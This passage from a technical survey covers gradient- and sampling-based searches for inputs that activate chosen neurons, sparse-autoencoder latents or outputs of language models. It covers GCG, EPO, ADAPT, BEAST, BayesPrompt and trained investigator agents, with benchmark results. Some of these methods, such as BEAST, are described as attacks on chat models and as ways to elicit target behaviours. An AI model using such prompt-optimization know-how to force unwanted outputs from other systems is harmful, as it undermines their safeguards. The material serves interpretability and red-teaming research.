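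Even with perfect estimates, the search could still get stuck in local optima. Suppose a neuron responds to "juicy", which consists of the tokens "juic" and "y", and the prompt currently ends in "red fruit". The scores might be as follows.

| Last two tokens | Score |
|---|---|
| red, fruit | 3 |
| juic, fruit | 1 |
| red, y | 1 |
| juic, y | 9 |

Either swap alone lowers the score by 2, but both together raise it by 6. If no other swap helps, "red fruit" is a local optimum.

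The gradient estimate can't identify the better pair because a first-order estimate for two swaps is the sum of the two separate estimates, with no term for how the tokens interact. Even if both separate estimates were exactly right, their sum would predict a loss of 4. Testing all pairs directly is infeasible because 20 positions form 190 pairs, each with 50,000² possible replacements, for a total of about 475 billion double swaps.

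HotFlip's beam search partly solves this problem. It keeps the ten best texts at every step, so a text with half of the word in place can remain in the search until a later step adds the other half, as long as it ranks among those ten. GCG can also move to a worse prompt, but it would choose "juic fruit" only if all the other candidates in that step scored even lower.

Even a latent that responds to a single token can be hard to activate. Cardoso and colleagues compare finding that token to finding a needle in a haystack, because there may be no way to tell whether a prompt without the token is close.

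Repeated runs show how often the search gets stuck. Cardoso and colleagues took 50 latents from the last three layers of Gemma 2 2B, favouring the difficult ones, and ran GCG on each latent three times from each of two starting prompts. Between runs with the same latent and starting prompt, which differed only in their random draws, the gap between the best and worst results was typically 20% of the highest activation found in real text. Starting from a prompt the model had written itself led to a higher activation than starting from random tokens in 62% of the comparisons.

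Dinh Ho and colleagues, in contrast, found that the success rate of their suffixes varied by no more than 2 percentage points between random seeds. The two results are compatible because many different suffixes can switch a model's output between "Apple" and "BBC", and all of them count as successes, so it matters little if each run ends in a different local optimum. When the aim is the highest possible activation, a run that ends in a merely local optimum misses that maximum. For explaining a neuron or a latent, it is therefore much safer to run the search several times from different starts than to trust a single result.

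### Reproducing a steering vector with real tokens

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) makes a direct comparison to show how much is lost by restricting the input to real tokens. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour in a particular way. Akar made one for answering in German by averaging a model's activations on German prompts with German answers, then subtracting the average for the same texts in English. Akar tests whether a suffix can have the same effect without the vector being added to the activations.

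Akar first added the vector at four layers, at the fixed formatting tokens that separate the user's text from the model's answer, and recorded the resulting activations t. GCG then searched for a suffix of 20 tokens that would produce the same activations a at the same places. In other words, it maximized

f = −Σ ‖a − t‖²,

where the sum runs over the four layers and all the formatting tokens. Akar ran a separate search of 250 steps for each of 30 English prompts.

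Gemma-2-2B answered 90% of the prompts in German with the steering vector itself and 86.7% with the suffixes, a difference of one prompt. With the suffixes, Qwen3-1.7B answered 96.7% of the prompts in German, and two slightly larger models answered 96.7% and 100% in German.

Much of this success comes from the choice of score. Akar also ran GCG with the more usual aim of making the model begin its answer with a particular sentence, here a German sentence saying that the answer would be in German. This worked for only 36.7% of the prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 83.3% on Qwen3-1.7B, though a different sentence might have worked better. Bäuerle and Wexler had a similar experience with BERT, where a whole layer was an easier target than a single neuron.

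The match also works roughly in reverse. Akar measured how the finished suffixes shifted Gemma-2-2B's activations, averaged these shifts over the 30 prompts, and used the average as a new steering vector. At the strength used above, this vector made the model answer 80% of the same prompts in German.

To compare this with soft prompts, Akar replaced the 20 tokens with 20 free vectors and optimized them by gradient descent to match the same activations. The table shows the share of German answers at two strengths of the steering vector. The results above used strength 2.

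| Model | Strength | Real tokens | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

At strength 1, the soft suffix does far better than real tokens on Gemma-2-2B. Akar concludes that restricting the suffix to real tokens limits the method, but GCG may have failed to find a 20-token text that would do as well. At strength 2, the gap on Gemma-2-2B shrinks to two prompts, and on Qwen3-1.7B the real tokens do better because the soft suffixes often led to empty answers. Akar suspects that the vector was too strong there and pushed the activations to values at which the model could no longer write. If so, the real tokens did better partly because they matched the target less closely.

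Small differences in these numbers mean little because there were only 30 prompts. Running Gemma-2-2B at higher numerical precision raised the rate for real tokens at strength 1 from 53.3% to 70.0%, and Akar says a change of that size is within the variation between random seeds. None of the soft suffixes produced a German answer once Akar converted them to text by replacing each vector with its nearest token, which is a much clearer result.

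Akar also tried starting GCG from the words "Please answer in German" instead of a row of x's. The success rate stayed the same on two models and fell by one or two prompts on the other two. Akar takes this as evidence that GCG optimizes each token independently and does not preserve coherence between them. The optimization is not fully independent, because every forward pass tests a new token together with the rest of the suffix. The success rates were also already so high that a better start could barely have raised them. But the score does not reward readability, so GCG can replace the words of a readable sentence one token at a time whenever that brings the activations closer to the target.

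## Finding text that activates a chosen neuron or feature

GCG works with any score that has a gradient, so it can also search for text that activates a chosen neuron or SAE latent. But it tends to produce gibberish that mixes languages, scripts and fragments of words, so a person has to guess which part causes the activation. It also often gets stuck at a weak activation. Several methods published since 2024 build on GCG to fix one or both of these problems.

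### EPO: several fluency penalties at once

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which adds a fluency penalty to the score. For a prompt t, it maximizes

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ H(t),

where f(t) is the activation and H(t) is the average cross-entropy per token. The number λ sets the exchange rate between the two. At λ = 2, for example, a swap that raises the cross-entropy by 1 is worthwhile only if it raises the activation by more than 2.

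The right λ is hard to choose in advance, since it depends on the neuron and on how much nonsense the reader will put up with. EPO therefore searches with several values at once and keeps one prompt for each. Thompson and colleagues used prompts of 12 tokens and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. One step of their search goes as follows:

1. For each of the eight prompts, a backward pass gives the gradient of L_λ, and the search shortlists the 512 tokens with the best gradient estimates at every position.
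2. It makes 32 copies of each prompt and swaps one token in each copy for a token from the shortlist.
3. It runs the model on all 256 copies to get their real activations and cross-entropies.
4. For each λ, it keeps the copy with the highest L_λ.

The same copy can be selected for several values of λ, whichever prompt it came from. When Thompson and colleagues allowed each copy to be selected only once, the results were much worse. With a single prompt and λ = 0, the procedure is the same as GCG.

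Every 30 steps, EPO also restarts. It picks a random λ between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the best prompt for that value, so the population spreads out again from one prompt. This helps EPO escape local optima.

A 300-step run produces a Pareto frontier, the set of prompts that no other prompt from the search beats on both activation and fluency. In the search for "dog", f is the "dog" logit minus the next-highest logit, and three of the prompts on the frontier score as follows.

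| Prompt | Lead of "dog" | Cross-entropy | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from … startle your | 0.97 | 4.51 | 0.52 | −3.54 | −44.1 |
| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 3.24 | 5.34 | 2.71 | −2.10 | −50.1 |
| canine not running … shown standing1. > The | 4.57 | 8.81 | 3.69 | −4.24 | −83.6 |

Each of the three prompts scores best at a different λ. The frontier also contains a version of the first prompt that ends in "a" instead of "your". It is slightly more fluent, but it leaves "dog" 1.58 below the most likely token. The jumble that begins "canine reading Bh triv" gains only 0.05 over the third prompt but adds 1.03 to the cross-entropy, so it would score best only if λ were below about 0.05.

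Some of the fluent prompts are easy to understand. In the search for "grand", one prompt was "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", which presumably leads to "grand opening".

### Sixty runs on one neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times, from different random prompts, on the Pythia-12B neuron that fires for "example" and similar phrases. The highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, or from 0 to 8.6 when counting only prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. Many unrelated texts can activate this neuron up to about 5, so a single run could have produced a prompt that had nothing to do with examples.

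The runs showed that, besides "exmaple", the neuron responds to "Exsample", "exampl" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Some prompts combined several triggers, such as "ie example, if", which produced an activation of 6.71 at an ordinary cross-entropy of 3.81. This suggests that the neuron detects several phrases separately and adds their contributions. At a cross-entropy of about 4, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any text in 500 million tokens of the Pile.

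To see which tokens in a prompt matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements at each position and recorded how far the activation fell. One neuron in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while a neuron in layer 17 depended more on earlier context.

EPO did not make it clear what one neuron in layer 3 responds to. Its prompts activated the neuron more strongly than the best real text, which reached 4.6, but they contained words like "nodal" and "subsystem", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending". A higher activation explains little if the neuron responds to several unrelated things even at its strongest. This should be less of a problem for SAE latents, which most later work uses as targets.

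### Rewriting several tokens at once

EPO still changes one token at a time, so it can't easily turn one fluent sentence into another when all the intermediate versions are ungrammatical or incoherent. Graham and colleagues developed two variants that occasionally let another model rewrite larger parts of the text.

Every 50 steps, EPO-Assist shows GPT-4o the current prompts, ranked by activation. GPT-4o looks for a pattern and writes new candidates. These must include both grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts and guesses at what else might activate the latent. The candidates join the population, and the gradient search continues.

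EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a language model that fills in missing tokens using the text on both sides. Every 15 steps, EPO-Inpainting freezes the quarter of the tokens that activate the latent most, and each remaining token has a 25% chance of being frozen too. LLaDA then rewrites the rest, which is about 20 tokens in a 36-token prompt. This works only when the score can be divided among the tokens, so Graham and colleagues did not use it for scores based on the model's output.

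Neither variant adds much computing time. One EPO step took about 1.05 seconds on the graphics processor used, so 150 steps took a little over two and a half minutes. GPT-4o added about 20 seconds and LLaDA about 6.

### ContextBench: latents and stories

Graham and colleagues tested these methods on ContextBench, a set of tasks that require text to be effective and fluent. One part uses 205 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, chosen to differ in how often they fire, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages.

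The win rates below cover the 102 Gemma latents. For each latent, Graham and colleagues compared the highest activation each method achieved on text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. GPT-4o, as a method of its own, was given the latent's published description and top real examples but had no access to the activations.

| Method | Beats EPO | Beats GCG | Beats real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
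| EPO | – | 92.4% | 95.1% |
| EPO-Assist | 57.0% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 60.0% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 6.3% | – | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 17.9% | 17.3% |

The gradient is clearly useful here. GPT-4o could imitate the real examples but rarely improved on them, and it went wrong when the published description was misleading. The optimized prompts showed that one latent with a misleading description mostly fires on the number "1". The differences between EPO and its variants are much less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for EPO-Inpainting's 60.0% runs from 50.5% to 69.6%.

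The range of 3 to 9 is also generous, because the third "dog" prompt in the table above would count as fluent despite its stray punctuation (its cross-entropy under Pythia-12B is 8.81). Cross-entropy seems a reasonable measure of fluency, since five people rated 80 of the modified story sentences and ranked them in nearly the same order as cross-entropy did (a rank correlation of 0.94).

The other part of the benchmark consists of 100 handwritten stories with five target words each, or 500 tasks, though the main results use only the first target word for each story. The method may rewrite one sentence to make the target word a more likely continuation than the original word. In one story, Max goes hiking, and the model predicts that he will reach the summit "triumphant" rather than "injured", the target word. EPO made an edit that a person might make, changing a sentence about checking the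 forecast and packing extra water to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

Other solutions were less helpful. One mentioned shingles and fever, which made "rash" a more likely description of the healthcare plan by using the word's other meaning. In another story, EPO added "however" to the end of a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, and the model then predicted that the house was "vulnerable" instead of "secure". Graham and colleagues checked 20 random stories and found that one of EPO's solutions used a double meaning and one used a conjunction. EPO inserted the target word itself in 8 of the 20, and EPO-Assist did so in 2. A filter that rejects the target word would prevent this, as in the search for "dog".

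GPT-4o did best on the stories, beating EPO on 87.5% of them and EPO-Assist on 83.3%. But it was given the target word, while the copy of GPT-4o inside EPO-Assist was given only the story and the current candidates. EPO-Assist beat EPO on 68.8% of the stories, although the average improvement among its fluent outputs was slightly smaller (1.65 against 1.80). EPO-Assist produced 1,597 fluent outputs compared with EPO's 374, so it may have done better mainly because there were more to choose from. GCG produced no outputs in the fluency range.

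### Beam search and ADAPT

A search can also avoid gibberish by taking its tokens from the model's own predictions. BEAST, which began as an attack on chat models, builds a prompt from left to right with a beam search. At each step, it

1. takes the prompts currently in the beam,
2. extends each with several different next tokens, sampled from those the model considers likely,
3. computes the score of every extended prompt and keeps the best ones as the new beam.

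Cardoso and colleagues used a beam of 128 prompts with 32 extensions each, so every step tested 4,096 candidates. BEAST needs no backward pass, and the forward pass that scores a candidate also gives the predictions for its next token. It can also find some two-token words. If "juic" scores well enough to stay in the beam, the model is likely to predict "y" next.

BEAST's weakness is that it can't revise text it has already generated. Cardoso and colleagues measure a latent's activation at the last token, and every extension adds a new last token. If a latent fires only for one word, the easiest way to keep the score high is to repeat that word, though it might be better to leave the word at the end and improve the text before it.

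ADAPT combines beam search with token swaps. It first runs three separate beam searches, which can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as append them. The best prompts become the starting population, divided into three groups. In each of 25 further steps, ADAPT chooses at random between GCG's gradient-guided swaps and swaps sampled from the model's predictions. The sampled swaps can supply tokens that the gradient estimate undervalues.

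Each group is guaranteed two places in the population. The remaining places go to the candidates that improve most on their group's previous best, up to a limit per group. Without these rules, slight variations of one prompt could quickly fill the population.

ADAPT also introduces its fluency penalty gradually. At step t, the penalty weight is

λ_t = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid))),

which starts near zero, reaches half its maximum at step t_mid and then levels off. The number s controls how sharply it rises. Users can also set a cross-entropy threshold below which a prompt pays no penalty. The search can thus look for a strong activation first and tidy up the text afterwards.

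Cardoso and colleagues tested the methods on 486 latents of Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers, and compared the highest activation each method reached, regardless of fluency. ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the latents, EPO on 78.6% and BEAST on 84.0%. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. The two often failed on different latents, which helps explain why combining them works.

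ADAPT can also search for text that activates two latents at once. Adding the two activations would let the search raise one and ignore the other, so Cardoso and colleagues instead maximize

(a^0.1 + b^0.1)^10,

where a and b are the activations. If both are 5, this comes to 5,120, but if one is 10 and the other 0, it comes to only 10. For one latent about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. A corpus may not contain any such combination. Some pairs are impossible, though, for instance when each latent responds only to its own specific word.

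### Why two benchmarks rank GCG and EPO differently

Two comparisons of EPO and GCG on SAE latents of Gemma 2 2B seem to contradict each other. EPO beat GCG on 92.4% of the latents in ContextBench, but GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of those in the ADAPT benchmark.

This is partly because ContextBench excludes text outside its fluency range. GCG produced only 124 outputs within that range, covering 80 latents, while EPO produced 754, covering 101. Cardoso and colleagues compared raw activations, so they counted GCG's gibberish in full.

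They also gave GCG six independent prompts per latent and counted only the best. EPO had six prompts too, but it selects them from a shared population and assigns them different penalties, up to λ = 15, so few were optimized mainly for high activation. Graham and colleagues ran GCG with a single prompt, from three different starts, and EPO with a population of eight.

The number of prompts probably matters a lot, because the fluency range can't explain the whole difference. When Graham and colleagues included all outputs, however unreadable, EPO's activations still averaged 3.33 times the best real example's, and GCG's averaged 2.18 times. Which method does better also depends on the optimization target. When they optimized the average activation over all tokens in a prompt instead of the highest, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of the latents, even within the fluency range.

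*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) compares GCG and EPO more fairly. It uses 64 activation vectors that Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model, produced on real text. GCG and EPO searched for 32-token strings whose activations pointed in the same direction as each target vector, and each method could test about 76,500 candidates per target. GCG scored slightly higher on the cosine similarity that both were maximizing. When the average activation, which all texts share to some extent, was subtracted, the two were practically tied, at 0.390 for GCG and 0.396 for EPO.

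GCG's strings had an average cross-entropy of 13.22, about as high as that of random tokens, while EPO's averaged 4.91. With equal numbers of candidates, EPO therefore produced much more fluent strings with almost no loss of similarity. It took 3.4 times as long, mostly because of the extra computation for the fluency penalty.

### Does fluency make a better explanation?

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more likely to occur in real use and reveal more about how the model works. Cardoso and colleagues doubt that fluency is needed to interpret latents. An activation search doesn't have to get past a filter that blocks strange text, as an attack might. An attack can also succeed by many routes, whereas the score in an activation search specifies which part of the model should respond.

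They tested two possible benefits. The first was that a penalty might keep the search from getting stuck in regions of gibberish. They added penalties of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 to GCG on 50 mostly difficult latents, but higher penalties led to lower activations.

The other possible benefit is results that are easier for people to understand. Three raters, one of them an author of the study, judged prompts for 60 latents on a scale from 1 (no visible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the real examples). GCG's prompts scored about the same with a penalty of 1 as with no penalty, and ADAPT's prompts scored significantly higher than both. For GCG without a penalty, stronger activation correlated with higher ratings (0.645), and the prompts that activated a latent more strongly than the best real example were overwhelmingly understandable.

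These ratings are limited evidence about fluency because the raters saw an explanation of each latent and its top real examples next to the prompts. They therefore judged whether a prompt fitted a known pattern. Fluency might help more with the harder task of discovering an unknown pattern from the prompt alone. ADAPT also starts from text that is likely under the model and penalizes disfluency, so its success isn't evidence that fluency is unnecessary.

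The penalty may also have failed because of the search that used it. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, looked for questions q that would make a small Llama model give a known answer a. They argue that unreadable prompts arise because searches maximize P(a|q), the probability of the answer, and leave out P(q), the probability that anyone would write the question. By Bayes' rule, the most plausible question maximizes

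log P(a|q) + log P(q).

The second term is the negative of the total cross-entropy of the question, so for a question of ten tokens the formula is the same as EPO's with f = log P(a|q) and λ = 10. Probability theory therefore determines how much weight to give fluency when the target is an output, but not when it is an activation, because an activation isn't a log-probability.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues gave this full objective to GCG, and its prompts were still noticeably less fluent than those from a method that samples questions instead of looking for the best one. The sampler repeatedly proposes to replace, insert or delete tokens and accepts the new question q′ with probability

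min(1, π(q′)Q(q|q′) / [π(q)Q(q′|q)]),

where π(q) = P(a|q)P(q) and Q(q′|q) is the probability of proposing q′ from q. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, it always accepts a better question and accepts one that is a quarter as probable 25% of the time. This allows it to pass through worse texts on the way to better ones.

Across 371 questions and answers, the sampled questions were the most fluent, though they made the answer slightly less likely than the original questions did. The sampler started from questions written by a model trained to work backwards from answers, while GCG started from random tokens, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the result suggests that adding a fluency penalty to GCG is a weak test of whether fluency helps, because GCG may be unable to reach fluent prompts.

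*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence that an activation alone can mislead. It used a version of GCG that could replace or add only one token in a text. In most tests, this changed which latents were active, for example by switching on a latent that had been active only for an unrelated text. In one case, replacing one token doubled the overlap between the active latents of two unrelated texts.

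Li and colleagues assume that changing one token barely changes the meaning, but a token such as "not" can reverse it. Their test also counts a latent as active whenever its activation is above zero. Cardoso and colleagues point out that latents can interfere with one another, especially at low activations, so the two sets of results are fairly consistent. A weak activation in an odd text provides little evidence about the concept behind a latent, while an activation above that of any real example provides much better evidence.

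Fluency is not enough to make generated text good for explaining a latent. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a language model to write fluent text that activates a given latent, then asked another model to describe each latent from 16 such texts. They tested how well the descriptions predicted which new passages would activate the latent. Accuracy was 0.680, compared with 0.810 for descriptions based on 16 real passages and 0.5 for guessing. The descriptions from generated text were too narrow and covered only 38% of the passages that activated the latent, compared with 71% for those from real text. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suspect that the generated texts were too similar to one another. If so, several different prompts may explain a latent better than one very fluent prompt.

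### The cost compared with searching a corpus

A run of EPO with the original settings tests 76,800 prompts of 12 tokens, or about 920,000 tokens. Scanning 500 million tokens of the Pile processes as many tokens as about 540 runs, so if one run per neuron were enough, EPO would take less computation than the scan for up to about 540 neurons. With 60 runs per neuron, as for the "example" neuron, it would take less for only about nine. These figures leave out EPO's backward passes, which add a little more computation.

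De Schamphelaere and colleagues measured computing time for their larger model on an H200, a recent Nvidia processor. GCG took 275 seconds per target and EPO took 932. Searching a 10-million-token corpus took about 54 minutes for 512 targets, or 6.3 seconds per target. In the time of one corpus search, GCG could process about 12 targets and EPO between three and four.

The corpus search also gave better results in that experiment, beating GCG on 80% of the 64 targets and EPO on 88%. The targets were whole activation vectors from real passages, so a similar passage in the corpus had a good chance of matching them. In ContextBench, however, optimized prompts usually beat real text at activating latents. A latent is a single direction, and a prompt containing many triggers can activate it more strongly than ordinary text does.

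Thompson and colleagues also tested EPO on directions in Pythia-12B's activations that were chosen at random and so had no special connection to any real passage. EPO's text aligned the activations with these directions better than the best text in 100 million tokens of the Pile, but only when gibberish was allowed. With the cross-entropy limited to 6, the best Pile text did slightly better.

The website Neuronpedia already shows the real text examples that most strongly activate each latent in many public SAEs, so looking at them first takes almost no effort. Optimization saves the most computation when there are only a few new directions to study and nobody has scanned a corpus for them. For a well-documented latent, optimization is useful for finding triggers that the corpus lacks.

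## Using generative models to keep inputs realistic

A fluency penalty lowers the score of unrealistic text, but the search still takes place in a space that is almost entirely nonsense. The candidates can instead come from a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic images or text. Researchers first tried this with images.

### Searching a generator's code

An image generator turns a list of numbers, called a code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, optimized the code instead of the pixels. If G(c) is the picture drawn from code c, and f is the activation of the neuron under study, the search is for

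c* = arg max [f(G(c)) − λ‖c‖],

where ‖c‖ is the length of the code vector and λ was 0.005. The gradient runs from the neuron back to the picture and on through the generator to the code. The generator had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activations in a late layer of CaffeNet, an image classifier.

Every candidate was now an image the generator could produce, so the results had natural colours and showed whole, recognizable objects. But parts of the images may have nothing to do with the neuron. If a neuron responds to a bird's beak and not to the branch below it, the generator may still include a branch because photographs of birds often do, and removing it would not increase the neuron's activation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that grass in an image optimized for the "lawn mower" neuron is evidence that the neuron responds to grass. The evidence would be stronger if the search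 had started from plain pixels, because a generator trained on photographs may put grass around any lawn mower.

They tested whether the generator makes every image look natural. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered photographs were cut into quarters and rearranged for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. With the same generator, optimizing images for the altered-class neurons produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out details. So the generator can produce unnatural images when these activate the neuron more. This doesn't settle the question about the grass, because the classifiers had to tell altered photographs from ordinary ones, which trained their neurons to respond to the alterations.

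A picture's appearance is also a poor indicator of how well the search worked. Nguyen and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best-looking pictures, and found no correlation between a neuron's activation and how recognizable its picture was. Picture quality dropped for classifiers whose architectures differed from CaffeNet's, so an unclear picture may result from a mismatch between the classifier and the generator.

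Different starting points also tended to produce the same picture. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the picture was a close-up of a single plant against a green background, although real photographs of cardoons vary much more.

### The most probable input, given the behaviour

To get more variety, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, treated the problem as one of sampling. By Bayes' rule,

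p(x | behaviour) ∝ p(x) p(behaviour | x),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The prior p(x) is the probability of the input before anyone knows how the model responded. Multiplying it by the probability that the input produces the behaviour gives the posterior, which says how probable each input is once the behaviour has occurred.

When the behaviour is that a classifier gives the answer y, each step changes the image as follows:

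x ← x + ε₁ ∂log p(x)/∂x + ε₂ ∂log p(y | x)/∂x + noise.

The ε₁ term moves the image towards ones that look realistic, the ε₂ term moves it towards ones that the classifier labels y, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one picture. Plain gradient ascent has only the ε₂ term, so it can produce an image that the classifier labels "bell pepper" but a person wouldn't recognize as one. Some regularizers amount to crude priors. For example, shrinking all the pixel values slightly at each step is the same as assuming that p(x) is a bell curve centred on zero.

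Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but the update needs only the gradient of log p(x). Nguyen and colleagues estimated this gradient with a network trained to remove random noise from its input. If R(x) is the cleaned version of x and σ² is the variance of the noise used in training, the gradient is roughly (R(x) − x)/σ². Sampling pixels this way worked poorly, so they sampled codes instead and made the generator part of the noise-removing network. The resulting images of cardoons came closer to the variety of real photographs.

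For text, a language model provides p(x) directly. Suppose three prompts of 12 tokens could each elicit some behaviour. The ordinary question below has the average cross-entropy of text from the Pile, and the gibberish has about the same cross-entropy as GCG's strings in the previous section. All logarithms are natural.

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | log p(x) | Chance of behaviour | Log of that chance | Sum |
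|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock question | 2.0 | −24.0 | 1 in 100,000 | −11.5 | −35.5 |
| Ordinary question | 3.7 | −44.4 | 5% | −3.0 | −47.4 |
| Gibberish | 13.2 | −158.4 | 100% | 0 | −158.4 |

The ordinary question produces the behaviour only once in 20 attempts, but its posterior probability is still about 10⁴⁸ times that of the gibberish. If the behaviour appears in normal use, gibberish of this kind almost certainly did not cause it.

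The stock question ranks first, however, even though it hardly ever produces the behaviour. The ranking is correct, because people ask that question so often that it accounts for more occurrences of the behaviour, but it is of little use to a researcher who wants to study the behaviour. Giving the prior less weight changes the ranking. If log p(x) is multiplied by a weight w, the ordinary question ranks first when w is between about 0.03 and 0.42, and the gibberish ranks first when w is lower.

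### Penalties, proposals and samples

EPO uses the prior as a penalty, which steers the search towards fluent text, but many of the candidates it tests can still read poorly.

BEAST and EPO-Inpainting use the prior to propose tokens, so more of the candidates they test are plausible text. Choosing among the proposals by score alone can still produce odd results, such as BEAST's repeated words.

Sampling methods draw prompts according to their posterior probability. They return a range of prompts instead of the single best one, which is useful when a behaviour has several causes. However, they often need many steps and may never find the prompt with the highest score.

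### Sampling with gradients and noise

Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, avoid having to choose a weight for the prior. Their method, MuCoLa, looks for text that a language model finds probable and that also meets a constraint, such as a low predicted toxicity. They built it to control what a model writes, but the same procedure could look for prompts. For a constraint f(x) ≤ ε, it minimizes the energy

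E(x) = −log P(x) + μ(f(x) − ε),

where P(x) is the language model's probability for the text and μ is a multiplier that changes during the search. MuCoLa starts from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. In each round, it

1. computes the gradient of E with respect to every embedding,
2. moves each embedding e a small step against the gradient and adds random noise z, giving e − η ∂E/∂e + √(2ηβ) z,
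3. replaces each of the resulting vectors with the nearest token embedding,
4. updates the multiplier to max(0, μ + α(f(x) − ε)).

Here η and α are step sizes, and β sets the amount of noise, which shrinks over the run of up to 250 rounds.

To require that the behaviour have a probability of at least 1%, one could set f(x) = −log p(behaviour | x) and ε = 4.6. The stock question in the table has f = 11.5, which exceeds ε by 6.9, so μ would rise by 6.9α in every round the search stayed on that question, until the penalty for violating the constraint outweighed the question's high probability. The ordinary question has f = 3.0, which satisfies the constraint, so μ would fall while the search stayed on it and eventually reach zero, leaving only −log P(x) to minimize.

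Without the projection in step 3, most of the low-energy results were garbled text. Projecting in every round can trap a search at one token, as in the "cat" example earlier, but here the noise sometimes moves a vector far enough that it projects to a different token. The noisy update comes from Langevin dynamics, a method for drawing samples with probability proportional to exp(−E) in a continuous space. Langevin dynamics doesn't include the jump to the nearest token, so the results are only approximately samples from that distribution.

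The method also needs a gradient for every constraint, and all the models must share one embedding table, so Kumar and colleagues had to fine-tune a classifier to use GPT-2 Large's embeddings. A judge that takes a model's finished answer as input would be harder to include, because gradients can't pass through the answer's discrete tokens.

### BayesPrompt's random edits

BayesPrompt, the sampler of Nando Tezoh and colleagues, samples questions without gradients. In each round, it picks a random position and replaces text there 60% of the time, inserts a token 20% of the time, or deletes one 20% of the time. A replacement can change two tokens at once, which helps with words like "juicy". New tokens come either from a language model that reads the text to the left or from a reverse model that reads the answer and the text to the right. The sampler then accepts or rejects the edit by the rule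 given in the previous section.

That rule includes the probability of proposing each edit, so that the prior doesn't count twice. Suppose that, given the words to the left, the language model assigns a new token 20 times the probability of the old one. This makes the new question 20 times as probable up to that point, but the sampler is also 20 times as likely to propose the change as its reverse, so the two factors cancel. Whether the sampler accepts the change then depends on how well the new token fits both the words that follow and the answer.

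For the answer "Roger Federer", the sampler produced "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", while GCG with the fluency term produced "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel" from a random start. The sampler also fails sometimes, producing text such as "was the and fought in ww1 together too?"

Much of the sampler's success comes from its starting point. Nando Tezoh and colleagues also started GCG from the reverse model's questions, which they had used to start the sampler. With the fluency term, GCG's questions were then only slightly worse than the sampler's in both fluency and the probability of the answer. Without the term, they were still far less fluent, even with the better start. A good starting point and a prior therefore seem to matter more than sampling instead of optimizing.

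The sampler accepted only about 2% of its proposed edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that the sampler starts among probable questions and makes small refinements. The low acceptance rate could also mean that the sampler explores slowly and stays close to the reverse model's first suggestion.

### Training a model to write the prompts

The methods above start a new search for every target. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) moved most of the search into training. They trained an investigator model to read a desired output and write a prompt that elicits it from a target model. In their main experiments, both models were versions of Llama-3.1 8B.

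The simplest task is to make the target continue a prompt x with a specified text y. Li and colleagues train the investigator to maximize

E[log p_m(y | x)] + β₁H − β₂C,

where p_m is the target model's probability and E is the average over many texts y and the prompts written for them. H is the entropy of the investigator's prompts, which measures their variety, and C is their cross-entropy under the target, which is high for unnatural text. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the ideal investigator writes each prompt with exactly its posterior probability, p_m(x | y).

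Li and colleagues first trained the investigator to produce a passage from its continuation. They took a million 64-token passages from the web and had the target model continue each one, which is easy because it only requires running the model forwards. This training teaches the investigator to write prompts on the right topic, but the prompts don't reliably elicit the exact text.

The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each text y, the investigator writes several prompts, and the target's probability for y determines which prompt of a pair is the better one, x_w, and which is the worse one, x_l. Training then increases

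log σ(β[log(p_θ(x_w | y)/p_ref(x_w | y)) − log(p_θ(x_l | y)/p_ref(x_l | y))]),

where p_θ is the investigator, p_ref is a frozen copy from before the update, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the investigator stays to the copy. In effect, the better prompt becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

This made the prompts more effective but less varied. The investigator often learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the text itself, which works but explains almost nothing about the target.

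Li and colleagues therefore repeat DPO with a reward for prompts that earlier rounds would not have written. This is a form of Frank-Wolfe optimization, a classical method that builds a solution by averaging simpler ones. In round i, the reward is

log p_m(y | x) − λ log p^(i−1)(x | y),

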